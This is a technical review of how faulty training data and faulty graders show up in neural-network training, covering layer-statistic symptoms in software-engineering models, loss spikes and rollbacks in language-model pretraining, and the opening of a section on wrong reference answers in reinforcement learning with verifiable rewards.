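Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive if it has a long tail to the right. Kurtosis is high if extreme values are common. The upper limits are 1 for skewness and 3 for the absolute value of kurtosis. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3 by this formula, which would put healthy layers right on the limit. Many programs subtract 3 so that a bell curve scores zero, and Shah and colleagues seem to have used that version, since the rule takes an absolute value.

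These rules work only when a run is compared with clean runs. About 0.27% of a normal distribution lies beyond three standard deviations, so a healthy layer with 590,000 weights, a common size in models like BERT, has about 1,600 "outliers". Comparing summary statistics instead of single weights only reduces the problem. A network with 100 logged layers has 2,700 such statistics, and at the same rate about seven of them would look abnormal by chance. Shah and colleagues therefore looked for deviations that recurred across runs.

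### Symptoms by fault and type of data

The table shows the share of runs with each symptom. The figures for text and numeric data are averages over two models, while those for code come from Shah and cover only LineVul.

| Symptom | Wrong labels | Class imbalance | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code: biases near zero | 80% | 7% | 57% |
| Code: small weights | 87% | 23% | 63% |
| Code: unstable gradients | 73% | 53% | 17% |
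| Text: abnormal weight distribution | 13% | 40% | 82% |
| Text: skewed gradients | 48% | 20% | 68% |
| Text: large biases ("overfitting") | 3% | 85% | 38% |
| Numeric: few parameters updated | 43% | 80% | 18% |
| Numeric: vanishing gradients | 47% | 87% | 22% |
| Numeric: higher loss | 32% | 70% | 13% |

In code data, wrong labels had the strongest effect. On average across LineVul and CodeBERT, 83% of runs with wrong labels had small weights and 68% had unstable gradients. In LineVul, the mean weight of the affected layers was about 0.011, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in clean runs. Gradients ranged from $10^{-9}$ to 10, while clean runs stayed between 0.001 and 0.1.

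In text data, drift had the widest effect, raising the variance of the weights from about 0.64 to 2.3 and the skewness of the gradients from 0.2 to 2.9. Imbalance mostly affected the biases, whose median in the affected layers rose from 0.07 to 1.1.

In numeric data, imbalance came with all three symptoms. Gradients in the input layers were a million times smaller than in the output layers, compared with a hundred times smaller in clean runs. In some layers, up to 85% of the units received no updates. The training loss was about 1.5 times as high, at roughly 115 instead of 75 on OpenStack and 170 instead of 110 on Qt.

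The same fault therefore shows up as different symptoms in different rows of the table. Imbalance is associated with unstable gradients in code, large biases in text and vanishing gradients in numeric data. These differences can't be attributed to the type of data, because the tasks and models also differ.

Shah and colleagues also examined what some of the models had learned. For code, they measured LineVul's attention to each token. The model trained on clean labels focused on names such as "laddr" and "faddr", which are network addresses, while the one trained on wrong labels gave considerable attention to line breaks.

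For text, the researchers drew two-dimensional maps of DCCNN's internal representations. The maps of models trained on drifting data had a higher error, 0.32 instead of 0.26 in one layer and 0.24 instead of 0.14 in the next. The researchers take the higher error as a sign that the model separated duplicates from other reports less well. But the error measures how accurately a map reproduces the distances in a layer, and a layer can separate two classes perfectly and still be hard to represent accurately in two dimensions.

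### Missing preprocessing

The steps that Shah and colleagues left out differed by type of data:

- **Code:** they omitted stop-word removal, the separation of lines and the adjustment of inputs to a standard length. In LineVul, 67% of runs converged slowly, 53% had extreme biases and 70% had distorted weight distributions. The slow runs had output-layer weights and gradients below $10^{-6}$.
- **Text:** they omitted stemming and similar clean-up. In DCCNN, 63% of runs had extreme weights, from −2.16 to 2.54 instead of −0.1 to 0.1, and 53% had skewed biases.
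- **Numeric data:** they omitted normalisation or scaling. Between 67% and 77% of runs had "exploding" gradients, and between 60% and 70% had an unusually high variance in their weights, about 5.8 instead of 0.9.

These gradients ranged from −4.23 to 2.76, compared with −0.95 to 0.86 in clean runs. That is three to four times the normal range, but "exploding" is a strong word for it, because the term usually means that gradients grow until they are enormous or undefined.

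### Losses in accuracy

To estimate how much each symptom matters, Shah and colleagues compared the average accuracy of runs that had only that symptom with the average accuracy of the clean runs.

| Model | Clean data | Runs with one symptom of faulty data | Runs with one symptom of missing preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCCNN | 93.4% | 84.2–88.2% | 84.2–86.9% |
| BERT-based classifier | 89.6% | 82.2–86.1% | 81.2–83.9% |
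| DeepJIT | 73.1% | 64.1–69.2% | 65.9–67.4% |
| CodeBERTJIT | 89.6% | 80.2–84.9% | 82.1–84.4% |

The losses range from 3.5 to 9.4 percentage points, which seems large enough to matter. They don't show that a symptom causes a loss, since the fault could cause both.

The selection also leaves few runs to average. If the three numeric symptoms were independent, only about 3 of 60 runs on unbalanced data would have vanishing gradients without either of the other two. The published loss for vanishing gradients may therefore come largely from other faults or from a few unusual runs.

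Accuracy is a poor measure for the two defect models. DeepJIT's precision of 19.4%, recall of 71.0% and accuracy of 73.1% on clean data imply that only about 8% of the test changes were defective, and CodeBERTJIT's figures imply nearly the same share. A program that never predicted a defect would be about 92% accurate, which is higher than either model's accuracy even on clean data. DeepJIT's F1 score is more informative, and it fell from 31.3% to 25.5% in the runs with vanishing gradients.

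CodeBERTJIT's F1 scores are harder to use. Its precision of 36.8% and recall of 56.7% on clean data would give an F1 of 44.6%, but the reported value is 39.5%. Averaging over two very different datasets could explain the gap. But if the reported value is too low, F1 fell by more than reported.

### Six further datasets

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment on six more datasets to see whether the symptoms recur: D2A and Juliet for code, Spark and Mozilla for text, and Go and JDT for numeric data. They report that all the rates were within 1 to 5 percentage points of the original ones. When they trained on cleaned versions of these datasets, each symptom still appeared in 3% to 12% of runs, although the paper's introduction says that models trained on cleaned data had none.

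The new rates agree with those from the original experiment more closely than they should. For numeric data, they are 80.00%, 86.67% and 70.00%, exactly the original averages. Across all three types of data, five of the nine rates for faulty data are identical to two decimal places.

With 60 runs in each experiment, two equally likely symptoms would have the same count only about one time in ten. If the symptoms were independent, three such matches would happen less than once in a thousand times. They probably aren't independent, so the true chance is higher but still small. In the thesis, six of the nine rates match, and the set of matching rates is partly different.

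The wording adds to the doubt, because the new numeric rates are supposed to cover "label noise or class imbalance", whereas the identical original rates cover imbalance alone. Pooling the two original conditions would instead give about 62%, 67% and 51%. Somebody may have copied figures from one part of the paper to another. The training data and logs are public, so anyone could check, but until someone does, the six datasets add little to the original result.

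Shah and colleagues' main experiments cover only classification. They also ran a small trial on code summarisation, in which a model writes a description of a piece of code, but this is weak evidence that the same symptoms appear in models that generate text.

### Names that go beyond the measurements

Several symptoms are named after problems that their statistics don't establish. In text models, for example, "overfitting" means that the median bias is high. Shah and colleagues argue that large biases drown out the input, so that units give similar outputs whatever they receive. Such a model is underfitting, because it can't distinguish its training examples. Overfitting in the usual sense requires a gap between training and validation results, which a high bias doesn't establish.

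Large biases can also be the right response to unbalanced data. Only 5.2% of the Eclipse reports are duplicates. A model that knew nothing else about a report should have an output bias of

$$\ln\frac{0.052}{0.948} \approx -2.9$$

in favour of "duplicate", and for Hadoop, with 2.7% duplicates, the figure is about −3.6. This applies only to the output, while the study found high biases in dense layers more generally. Still, some of what it calls overfitting may be the model learning the class frequencies.

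Biases near zero are at least as ambiguous, because programmers often start a network's biases at exactly zero, and a small value may only mean that the bias hasn't moved much. In LineVul, the study treats values below 0.01 as a sign of slow learning and values of 0.5 or more as normal. For a model that starts from pretrained weights, neither number means much without the starting value. Yet DataGuardian, a monitoring tool built on these thresholds, reports label noise in its sample output when one layer has a mean bias of 0.0025. Recording how far each bias has moved would be better.

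The description "small weights" has a similar problem if it is based on the mean. If half of a layer's weights are −0.2 and half are 0.2, their mean is zero, but the weights aren't small. Initial weights usually average about zero because positive and negative values cancel. Shah also describes the weights as tightly clustered, which would be better evidence, but a direct measure of size, such as the root mean square, would avoid the problem.

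The final paper's abstract also contradicts its results. The abstract lists exploding gradients and overfitting as the effects of poor numeric data, but the body reports vanishing gradients, few updates and higher loss. Exploding gradients appeared when scaling was missing, and overfitting appeared in text data. An engineer who read only the abstract would therefore watch for gradients that are too large instead of too small.

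The higher loss is also hard to interpret. A loss of 75 can't be the average cross-entropy per example, because guessing evenly between two classes gives a loss of only 0.69. It is probably a sum over batches, which grows with the size of the dataset. If the unbalanced version had 50% more batches, that alone could make the sum 1.5 times as large. Imbalance would normally lower the loss, because a model that ignores its inputs has a lower average loss when one class is more common.

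Shah's explanation of the vanishing gradients is also incomplete. It is that units for the rare class receive few and small updates, and that this weak signal fades on its way back to the early layers. Backpropagation, the method that computes gradients, passes an error signal $\delta$ from layer $l+1$ to layer $l$ by

$$\delta_l = \left(W_{l+1}^{\top}\,\delta_{l+1}\right) \odot f'(z_l),$$

where $W$ holds the weights, $f'(z_l)$ is the slope of each unit's response and $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit. If the error at the output is ten times smaller, $\delta$ is ten times smaller in every layer, and the ratio between the layers stays the same. To change that ratio from a hundred to a million, imbalance would have to change the weights or switch units off. Inactive units are a possible cause, given how many received no updates, but the study doesn't separate cause from effect here.

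### What else differs between clean and faulty data

The comparison would be most convincing if each faulty dataset differed from its clean version in only one respect. That is hard to achieve because correcting labels can also change the class balance. In Big-Vul, 5.78% of functions are labelled vulnerable, and about 46% of those labels are wrong. Correcting them reduces the vulnerable class to about 3.1% of functions and raises the ratio of non-vulnerable to vulnerable functions from 16:1 to about 31:1.

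Several faults also occur together in the original data. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that up to 55% of the OpenStack and Qt data may have wrong labels, that about 20% of the samples are defective and that all the changes date from before 2014. A run marked "class imbalance" may therefore also contain wrong labels and drift. They also cite estimates that 25% of the samples in Big-Vul and 15% of those in Devign no longer reflect current vulnerabilities.

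Bhatia and colleagues found that the order in which they cleaned faults from defect-prediction data changed how well the models performed. Even a carefully cleaned dataset is therefore only one of several that could serve as the reference.

Some of the descriptions are inconsistent. The final paper dates the 74,376 Eclipse reports to 2001–2014, while the thesis dates the same number of reports to 2001–2007. The dates matter for a study of drift because they determine how much could have changed. Both versions also describe the defective changes as the majority in the analysis of imbalance, although elsewhere they are the minority.

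The "numeric" models also take text as input. DeepJIT and CodeBERTJIT extract features from the changed code and from commit messages, in which programmers describe their changes. Shah and colleagues examined which inputs influenced the predictions and reported words such as "deprecationwarning" and "QObject". Results from these models may not apply to a table that contains only measurements.

### A protocol for separating imbalance from overlap

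Dapaah, Makedonski and Grabowski designed *Training Dynamics of Neural Software Defect Predictors under Coupled Data-Quality Issues* to address part of this problem. They plan to vary class imbalance and class overlap separately, then together, and to measure both after every change. They expect to use 40 to 50 tables of software measurements and to train one small network for 100 epochs from each of five random starting points, or seeds.

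To create imbalance, they copy examples of the smaller class until the classes are equal, then remove some of these rows in steps until the ratio is 5 to 1. To create overlap, they delete ambiguous examples near the boundary between the classes. They then take the 25% of each class closest to the other class and move a growing share of them 80% of the way towards their nearest neighbour in the other class, without changing their labels. The validation and test data stay the same.

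C2 measures imbalance with the same score as Dapaah and Grabowski's earlier study, which is 0 for equal classes and rises towards 1. N1 measures overlap and, like the earlier study's overlap score, uses a minimum spanning tree. But N1 is the share of examples with at least one link to an example of another class, while the earlier score counted the links. With 20 such links among 100 examples, the earlier score is 0.20, but N1 can be anything from 0.21 to 0.40, so the earlier overlap threshold of 0.20 doesn't apply to N1.

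The coupling ratio shows how much a change meant for one condition also alters the other:

$$CR = \frac{|\Delta N|}{|\Delta T| + 10^{-6}},$$

where $\Delta T$ is the change in the intended measure and $\Delta N$ the change in the other one. Suppose that going from equal classes to a ratio of 2 to 1 raises C2 from 0 to 0.20 and lowers N1 from 0.30 to 0.18. The coupling ratio is $0.12/0.20 = 0.60$. The protocol flags anything from 0.50 up as strongly coupled, so a change in the gradients at this step couldn't safely be put down to imbalance.

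For the joint experiments, the interaction residual compares the combined effect with the sum of the separate ones:

$$\delta_m = d_m^{\text{joint}} - \left(d_m^{\text{imb}} + d_m^{\text{ov}}\right).$$

Each $d_m$ is the change, in standard deviations, in a statistic $m$ such as the ratio of first-layer to last-layer gradients. If that ratio falls by 0.9 under imbalance, by 0.4 under overlap and by 2.0 under both, the residual is $-2.0 + 1.3 = -0.7$. Under the protocol, a residual of at least 0.5 in either direction counts as an interaction if the pattern is stable. A pattern is stable if at least 70% of the datasets show a change in the same direction, fewer than 20% show one in the opposite direction, and four of the five seeds agree within a dataset.

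Agreement among seeds is a weak requirement, because at least four of five would agree by chance three times in eight. Agreement among datasets is much stricter, although different releases of the same program count as separate datasets and are likely to behave alike.

The planned changes also have side effects that C2 and N1 don't measure directly. If a table has 900 sound modules and 100 defective ones, the balanced version has 900 defective rows made from only 100 examples, while the 5-to-1 version has 180 made from the same 100. Duplication therefore falls as imbalance rises, and either could change the gradients. Moving an example deep into the other class without changing its label is also close to mislabelling it. The protocol notes both side effects and includes a partial check, which reduces the imbalance and overlap already in the data and tests whether the patterns weaken.

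No results from the plan seem to have been published yet. The plan states in advance that finding few or no stable patterns would count as a result, which is useful in a field where it is easy to find some statistic that differs.

### From a symptom back to its cause

An engineer has to reason in the opposite direction from these experiments, from a symptom to an unknown fault. Suppose that a numeric model has vanishing gradients, and that the cause must be wrong labels, imbalance or drift, all equally likely beforehand. From the rates in the table, the probability that it is imbalance is

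$$\frac{87}{47 + 87 + 22} \approx 56\%.$$

The same calculation for the other eight symptoms gives the most likely fault a probability of 50% to 67%, compared with 33% for a guess. The most informative symptom is large biases in models trained on text, which appeared in 85% of runs with imbalance but only 3% of runs with wrong labels.

Combining symptoms sometimes helps. In text data, an abnormal weight distribution without large biases is stronger evidence of drift than the weights alone. Combining the three numeric symptoms helps less, because all three are most common under imbalance and least common under drift.

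These probabilities are too favourable because they assume that the data contain one of three known faults, and runs on clean data can have the same symptoms. On the further datasets, vanishing gradients appeared in about 8% of runs even after cleaning. If one run in ten had an imbalance fault and the rest were clean, nearly half of the runs with vanishing gradients would be clean.

The experiments also include no case where the data are correct and the program is wrong. A bad learning rate, poor initial weights or too many layers can produce vanishing or exploding gradients, and the study gives no way to tell these causes from a data bug.

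A layer statistic is therefore good evidence that a run differs from a trusted reference, but weak evidence about the reason. It is most useful in a pipeline that runs regularly, because earlier runs of the same model can serve as the reference. If the gradients suddenly shrink after new data arrive, the sensible next step is to train the same code on the old data. If the gradients recover, the new data are the likely cause. Correcting one suspected fault at a time, with several seeds for each version, can then narrow it down.

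## Loss spikes in language-model pretraining and the data behind them

Shah and colleagues could train each model fifteen times and compare its layers with those of clean runs. That is too expensive for a large language model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models, the largest with about 375 billion weights. The team ran pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, only once for this model, over 450,000 steps and 15.1 trillion tokens.

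Large models also see most of their text only once, so a garbled web page affects a single training step. This makes the gap between training and validation loss less informative, because a training batch the model has never seen already serves as a kind of validation set.

Small errors also average out over a large batch. The largest *K2-Horizon* model trains on 33.5 million tokens per step, and the team deliberately left most of its machine-written maths solutions unchecked. The team argues that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of sound tokens, so the few wrong ones are ordinary label noise. It did filter out faults that spoil many tokens at once, such as text that repeats in a loop.

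The first sign of trouble in a pretraining run is often a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss above its recent level. Engineers can't repeat the whole run, but they can go back to a saved checkpoint (a rollback) and repeat the stretch around the spike. The result of this second pass is often the best evidence about the cause.

### Measuring a spike

A jump of 0.1 means little on a noisy curve and a lot on a smooth one. *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's report on an earlier model with 70 billion weights, therefore compares each loss with the recent noise:

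$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}_t}.$$

Here $y_t$ is the loss at step $t$, and $m_t$ is the median loss over the most recent 1% of the run's length. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between the loss and its running median over the same window. For normally distributed noise, the factor 1.4826 converts MAD to a standard deviation. A step counts as a spike if $z_t$ is above 5. *K2-Horizon* uses the same formula and groups neighbouring steps into one episode, which ends when $z_t$ has stayed below 2 for three steps.

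In one of its examples, the loss jumps from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step. With a MAD of 0.008,

$$z = \frac{1.07 - 0.89}{1.4826 \times 0.008} \approx 15.$$

The threshold of 5 corresponds to a loss of about 0.95 here. Normally distributed noise would exceed it about once in 3.5 million steps, so chance probably explains few of the flagged steps.

The median matters because a long spike distorts an ordinary average. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, use a simpler "spike score", the percentage of values at least seven standard deviations from the average of the last 1,000. Suppose the loss jumps to a new level and stays there. If the average includes the spike itself, then once 20 of the 1,000 values are high, the new level is only seven standard deviations above the average, however big the jump was. The score doesn't count further values at that level. The median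 hardly moves until about half the values in the window are high.

Neither formula gives advance warning of a spike, and the gradient norm gives little. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team modelled the chance that a spike would begin at each step of its largest run. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the gradient norm over the previous ten steps multiplied the odds by 1.8 to 1.9. Rises 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect. The team points out that even the late signal may be the start of the spike itself. In the first phase of the final run, only about one step in 2,500 began a spike, so a spike remains unlikely at any given step even when the odds nearly double.

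### Long repeats in the training text

The best evidence that text can cause spikes comes from OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its predecessor, OLMo-0424, had frequent spikes in the loss and even more in the gradient norm, and larger models had spikes more often. When Walsh and colleagues examined the batches where spikes occurred, they found many long repeated n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens). A table with "0.00" in hundreds of neighbouring cells would contain this kind of repetition.

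A filter now removes every document in which a span of 1 to 13 tokens repeats 32 or more times in a row. The shortest repeated stretch it removes is therefore 32 tokens for a one-token span and 416 tokens for a 13-token span. The training program also looks for such sequences as it loads the data and excludes them from the loss, so any that the filter missed produce no gradient.

A run with these sequences masked had clearly fewer gradient-norm spikes than a run without masking, but some remained. Masking also had no effect on the gradual growth of the gradient norm over the whole run, which was accompanied by more frequent spikes.

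Walsh and colleagues also found that the link between repeats and spikes was loose:

- The same sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not in a smaller one trained on the same data.
- A sequence could cause a spike in one data order and none after reshuffling.
- Sequences that appeared at a spike also appeared in batches without one.

The filter is therefore only part of the reason OLMo 2's curves are much smoother. The team also changed the starting weights, several internal normalisation steps and the optimiser's settings. In a test designed to produce spikes quickly, the new starting weights alone cut the gradient norm's spike score from 0.40 to 0.03.

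Repetition plausibly raises the loss through its effect on the gradient, even though repetitive text is usually easy to predict. The gradients from ordinary tokens point in many different directions and largely cancel out, while those from a phrase repeated hundreds of times point the same way and add up. If 1,000 tokens each contribute a gradient of size 1, the total is about 32 when the directions are random and 1,000 when they are identical. The repetitive batch itself may have a normal loss, with the jump appearing on the ordinary text that follows, after the update has damaged the model.

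Bad text can also raise the loss directly, but a large batch must contain a lot of it. The largest K2-Horizon model reads 4,096 sequences per step. Raising its loss from 0.89 to 1.07 would take about 64 sequences on which it did no better than guessing evenly among its 250,624 possible tokens. The jump would also end with that batch, so a spike that lasts many steps needs either a long series of bad batches or an update that harmed the model. Training logs normally record a batch's loss before the update it causes, so a search for the cause should also include the batches just before the jump.

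If a text-extraction program gets stuck and writes the same line 500 times, the repetition is a data bug. A long row of identical table cells may be a faithful copy of a web page. In that case it isn't a data bug, though it may still make sense to filter it out.

### The same batches in different models

*K2-Horizon* allows a more direct test of how much the text matters, because the team gave two pairs of models identical batches at each of 1.1 million steps. The model names below give the number of weights in billions. The 36B model uses fewer than 5 billion of its weights for each token.

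| Pair | Model | Spike episodes in the final run | Episodes on discarded branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.7B | 225 | 1 |
| First | 36B | 30 | 3 |
| Second | 7B | 403 | 106 |
| Second | 32B | 100 | 5 |

The spike counts within the two pairs differ by factors of 7.5 and 4 in the final runs, so the text alone does not determine when a model spikes. The first pair had the same peak learning rate and batch size, so the difference probably comes from the models' size and structure. Some of it may come from the measure, since $z$ compares each model with its own noise, and smaller bumps therefore count as spikes when the curve is smoother.

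These counts don't show whether the paired models spiked at the same steps. If spikes in the first pair were independent and evenly spread, the expected number of cases in which both models spiked within ten steps of each other would be only about 0.13. Even three or four such cases would be strong evidence that the text caused the spikes. Anyone can check this in the team's published training logs.

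The timing of spikes also suggests that a lower learning rate makes a batch less likely to cause one, whatever text it contains. Shuffling spreads bad text evenly, so if bad text were the only cause, 40% of spikes would fall in the first 40% of a run. In the *K2-Horizon* runs that kept the learning rate at its peak, 43% to 67% did. In the smallest model, whose learning rate fell over time, 91% did. *K2-V2* also used a falling rate, and the vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40%.

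The largest model's results are harder to interpret. Its first phase had 267 spike episodes in 210,000 steps, counting discarded branches, and its second had 109 in 240,000. Between the phases, the team changed the mixture of text but also threw away the optimiser's stored averages and raised the learning rate again from near zero. Any of these changes could have reduced the spikes.

### Bad text, optimiser state, or both

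Spikes can occur without any change in the data. In *AdaGC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) list four common sources: bad samples, faulty hardware, low numerical precision and poorly chosen settings. They reproduced spikes by changing the AdamW optimiser's settings and by computing one normalisation step at lower precision. For bad samples, they cite PaLM, Google's 540-billion-weight model from 2022.

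PaLM provides only limited evidence that bad text causes loss spikes. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) reports that PaLM's developers saw more than 20 spikes and, after each one, returned to a checkpoint and skipped several hundred batches. But when they replayed a batch that had triggered a spike, the spike did not reliably return. They suspected that the cause was a rare combination of a particular batch and a particular optimiser state.

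The optimiser's memory makes such a combination possible. Adam and its variants keep two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2.$$

The weight then moves by an amount proportional to $m/\sqrt{v}$. *SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a weight whose gradients have a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1, and inserts a single gradient of 10. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and both averages settled beforehand, the formulas give a next step about eight times the normal size, because $m$ changes faster than $v$. $m$ recovers after about 50 steps, but $v$ still retains 82% of the spike's contribution after 200, which keeps the later updates too small.

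With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the value in *K2-Horizon*, $v$ reacts faster and the first step is only about 1.6 times its normal size. This fits an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which raising $\beta_2$ triggered spikes. Because $v$ depends on earlier gradients, the same text can cause harm at one point in a run but not at another.

The training text still seems to affect how often spikes occur. Huang and colleagues trained small models on C4, a common collection of web text, and on SlimPajama, a cleaner one. In the first 1,000 steps, both datasets produced individual gradients more than 50 times their usual size, but SlimPajama produced fewer. The datasets differ in more than cleanliness, so this supports the OLMo 2 result but doesn't confirm it.

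I draw the same conclusion from this evidence as PaLM's developers and the Ling Team at Ant Group. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the Ling Team's report on a 290-billion-weight model, attributes spikes to specific combinations of data and optimiser state, and also to faulty hardware.

### The replays near step 199,540

In the first phase of the largest *K2-Horizon* run, the loss spiked from roughly 0.9 to 18 near step 199,555. Training restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at almost the same place. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542.

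When the team rolled back further, to step 196,000, the new run passed the same point without a spike, as did four later runs resumed at step 199,500. These results are evidence against a bad batch in a fixed data order, which the spike's earlier return within a window of five steps had suggested.

The loss spiked again near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and then near step 200,520, where the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times. It got past that point only after a rollback to step 200,000.

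*K2-Horizon* doesn't state whether every replay used the same batches. They probably did, because the team treats changing the data as a deliberate intervention, separate from an automatic restart. If so, the batches near step 199,540 were not enough to cause a spike alone, and the original checkpoint at step 199,500 must have been more prone to spiking than the model that the longer replay produced at the same step. It is still unknown whether those batches contributed at all, because a model in a bad enough state might have failed after 40 steps of any text. Testing this would have required a replay from the original checkpoint with different batches.

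### A test that implicates the data

Three kinds of replay can separate the text from the state of the model:

| Checkpoint | Batches | If the loss spikes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last one before the spike | Original, several times | The spike is repeatable | Hardware or rounding differences probably matter |
| The same one | Others from the same sources | The model's state or a program error is enough | The original text contributes |
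| One from a different branch or time | Original | The text is harmful in more than one state | The text needs a particular state |

The first row is the control, which is easy to leave out: resuming with the same data and the same random seed. Wang and colleagues removed a spike this way. FlashAttention, a widely used program for part of the model's computation, gives very slightly different gradients each time, and training was in such a fragile state that these differences were enough to prevent the spike. An engineer who had skipped a batch at that moment would have concluded that the batch caused the spike.

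The number of replays needed depends on how often the spike recurs when the run is replayed unchanged. If it recurs five times out of six, two replays with other batches would both be clean by chance only about 3% of the time. If it recurs half the time, five clean replays are needed for the same confidence.

If the text does contribute, the engineer can replace half of the suspect sequences, see whether the spike returns, and keep halving. Twelve rounds narrow a batch of 4,096 sequences to one. At three replays per round and 40 steps per replay, the search takes 1,440 steps, about 0.3% of the largest K2-Horizon run. It fails if the spike occurs only when several sequences are present together. Checking the batch for long repeats first may save most of the work.

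### Choosing a response

An engineer in the middle of an expensive run usually wants to get past the spike first and explain it later. The usual responses have rather different evidence behind them:

| Response | Evidence | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Half of the episodes in the first phase of *K2-Horizon*'s largest run lasted four steps or fewer | A wide spike can do lasting harm |
| Skip the batches | PaLM's developers got past more than 20 spikes this way | Discards good text along with any bad text |
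| Skip the update and retry the text later | The Ling Team reports a better loss curve and steadier benchmark gains | No separate test of each measure |
| Clip the gradient | Controlled comparisons on small and medium-sized models | The text stays in the data, and its effect is harder to see |
| Roll back | Ended the repeated spikes near step 199,540 | Repeats up to thousands of steps |

Waiting out narrow spikes is reasonable. *K2-V2* recommends rolling back only for wide ones, because these sometimes hurt the model's results on later tasks. The team behind *K2-Horizon* left 154 spike episodes in place in the final run of its largest model.

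To tell the two apart, its automatic monitor restarts the run if the loss stays above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeds 1.2 at least once. These limits suited the first phase, when the loss was about 0.88 near the end. After the change of text mixture, the normal loss started at 1.10 and was still 0.98 at the end of the second phase. Under the old limits, nearly every healthy ten-step window would have met the first condition, so only the 1.2 limit would have prevented a restart. *K2-Horizon* warns that such limits have to change when the loss level changes.

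Rollbacks take a lot of time and computation. Not counting returns to the latest checkpoint, the team rolled back 40 times during the two phases, 35 of them after a spike. The longest rollback undid 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens of training. Kumar and colleagues report that dealing with spikes in an earlier 65-billion-weight model took 30 extra days and 129.3 megawatt-hours of energy.

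The Ling Team's method uses fewer resources. When a wide spike appears, the training program skips the update and reinserts the text at random among later batches. If the spike persists, the program lowers the learning rate for that step. *Every FLOP Counts* presents this as a way to limit harm, but the retry could also serve as a rough form of the third test above, because text that causes a spike twice is worth inspecting.

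The most careful experiments are on gradient clipping. The common form caps the gradient norm at a fixed value, often 1.0. A fixed cap works poorly late in training, when normal norms may have shrunk to 0.2, because an abnormal norm of 0.9 still passes. Kumar and colleagues instead shrink a gradient if its norm is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the recent average. In runs of a 1-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.001, they counted 12 spikes without clipping (test loss 2.90), 6 with the fixed cap (2.33) and none with their method (2.18).

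Much of that gain comes from the high learning rate. At 0.0005, the rate at which the fixed cap worked best, their method lowered the training loss only from 2.27 to 2.24. At 0.005, both methods failed.

Wang and colleagues clip the gradient of each block of weights separately, relative to a running average of that block's past gradients. This removed all loss spikes by their measure in three models with up to 10 billion weights, and raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 2.5 points over a fixed cap on the whole gradient. But the method can be slow to adjust to a real change. With two of the settings they tried, a limit of 1.05 times the average and a smoothing factor of 0.99, the limit can grow by only 0.05% per step. If a new mixture of text doubled the normal gradient, clipping would keep reducing the gradients for about 1,400 steps.

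None of these clipping methods removes the text that caused the large gradient. If a pipeline keeps producing broken pages, clipping lets the run continue while the model goes on learning from them. It therefore helps to log the gradient norm before clipping and record which batches exceed the limit.

### Data faults without a spike

During a later training stage of the 3.7B model in *K2-Horizon*, the model's benchmark scores dropped at one checkpoint, by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro and 15 on GSM8K. The loss did not spike, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint tested. The cause could be the text the model trained on just before that checkpoint or something about the test.

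In *Every FLOP Counts*, the Ling Team reports similar drops after particular stretches of training text and attributes most of them to faulty data in those stretches. To find the faulty data, the team labels benchmark questions and training text by the ability they involve, such as a kind of reasoning. If scores fall on one ability, engineers can start by checking the recent text with the same label.

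## Wrong answers and faulty graders in reinforcement learning

After pretraining a language model, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train it further on tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems, coding exercises and database queries. The model attempts each task, and a checker compares the attempt with a stored answer or runs it against stored tests. The model receives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

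In reinforcement learning, the main curve that engineers watch in the log is the average reward, which training tries to raise. A wrong stored answer or a faulty checker changes both the reward and what the model learns, and sometimes the average reward rises while the model gets worse.

### One wrong answer and 16 attempts

The most popular RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts with each other. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

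$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s},$$

where $m$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation of the rewards for all the attempts at that question. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 12 of 16 attempts at a question are correct and the other 4 all make the same mistake. If the stored answer has that mistake, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The 4 wrong attempts get an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and the 12 correct ones get about −0.58. With the correct stored answer, these advantages would have been −1.73 and +0.58, so the wrong stored answer exactly reverses the update.

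If no attempt matches the stored answer, all 16 rewards are 0 and the group gives no training signal. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes "active" wrong answers, which the model can produce, from "inactive" ones, which it can't. An inactive wrong answer only wastes the question, whereas in supervised training every wrong label affects the weights.

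When a share $p$ of the attempts in a group match the reference answer, each match gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so rarer matches are reinforced more strongly. One match in 16 gets an advantage of 3.87. If the reference answer is wrong and the model gives it 2% of the time, it has no effect in about 72% of groups of 16, because no attempt matches it, and a large effect in the rest.

### Wrong stored answers and faulty checkers

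A wrong stored answer affects one question every time it comes up, while a faulty checker makes mistakes on many questions, usually depending on how the model writes its answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors.

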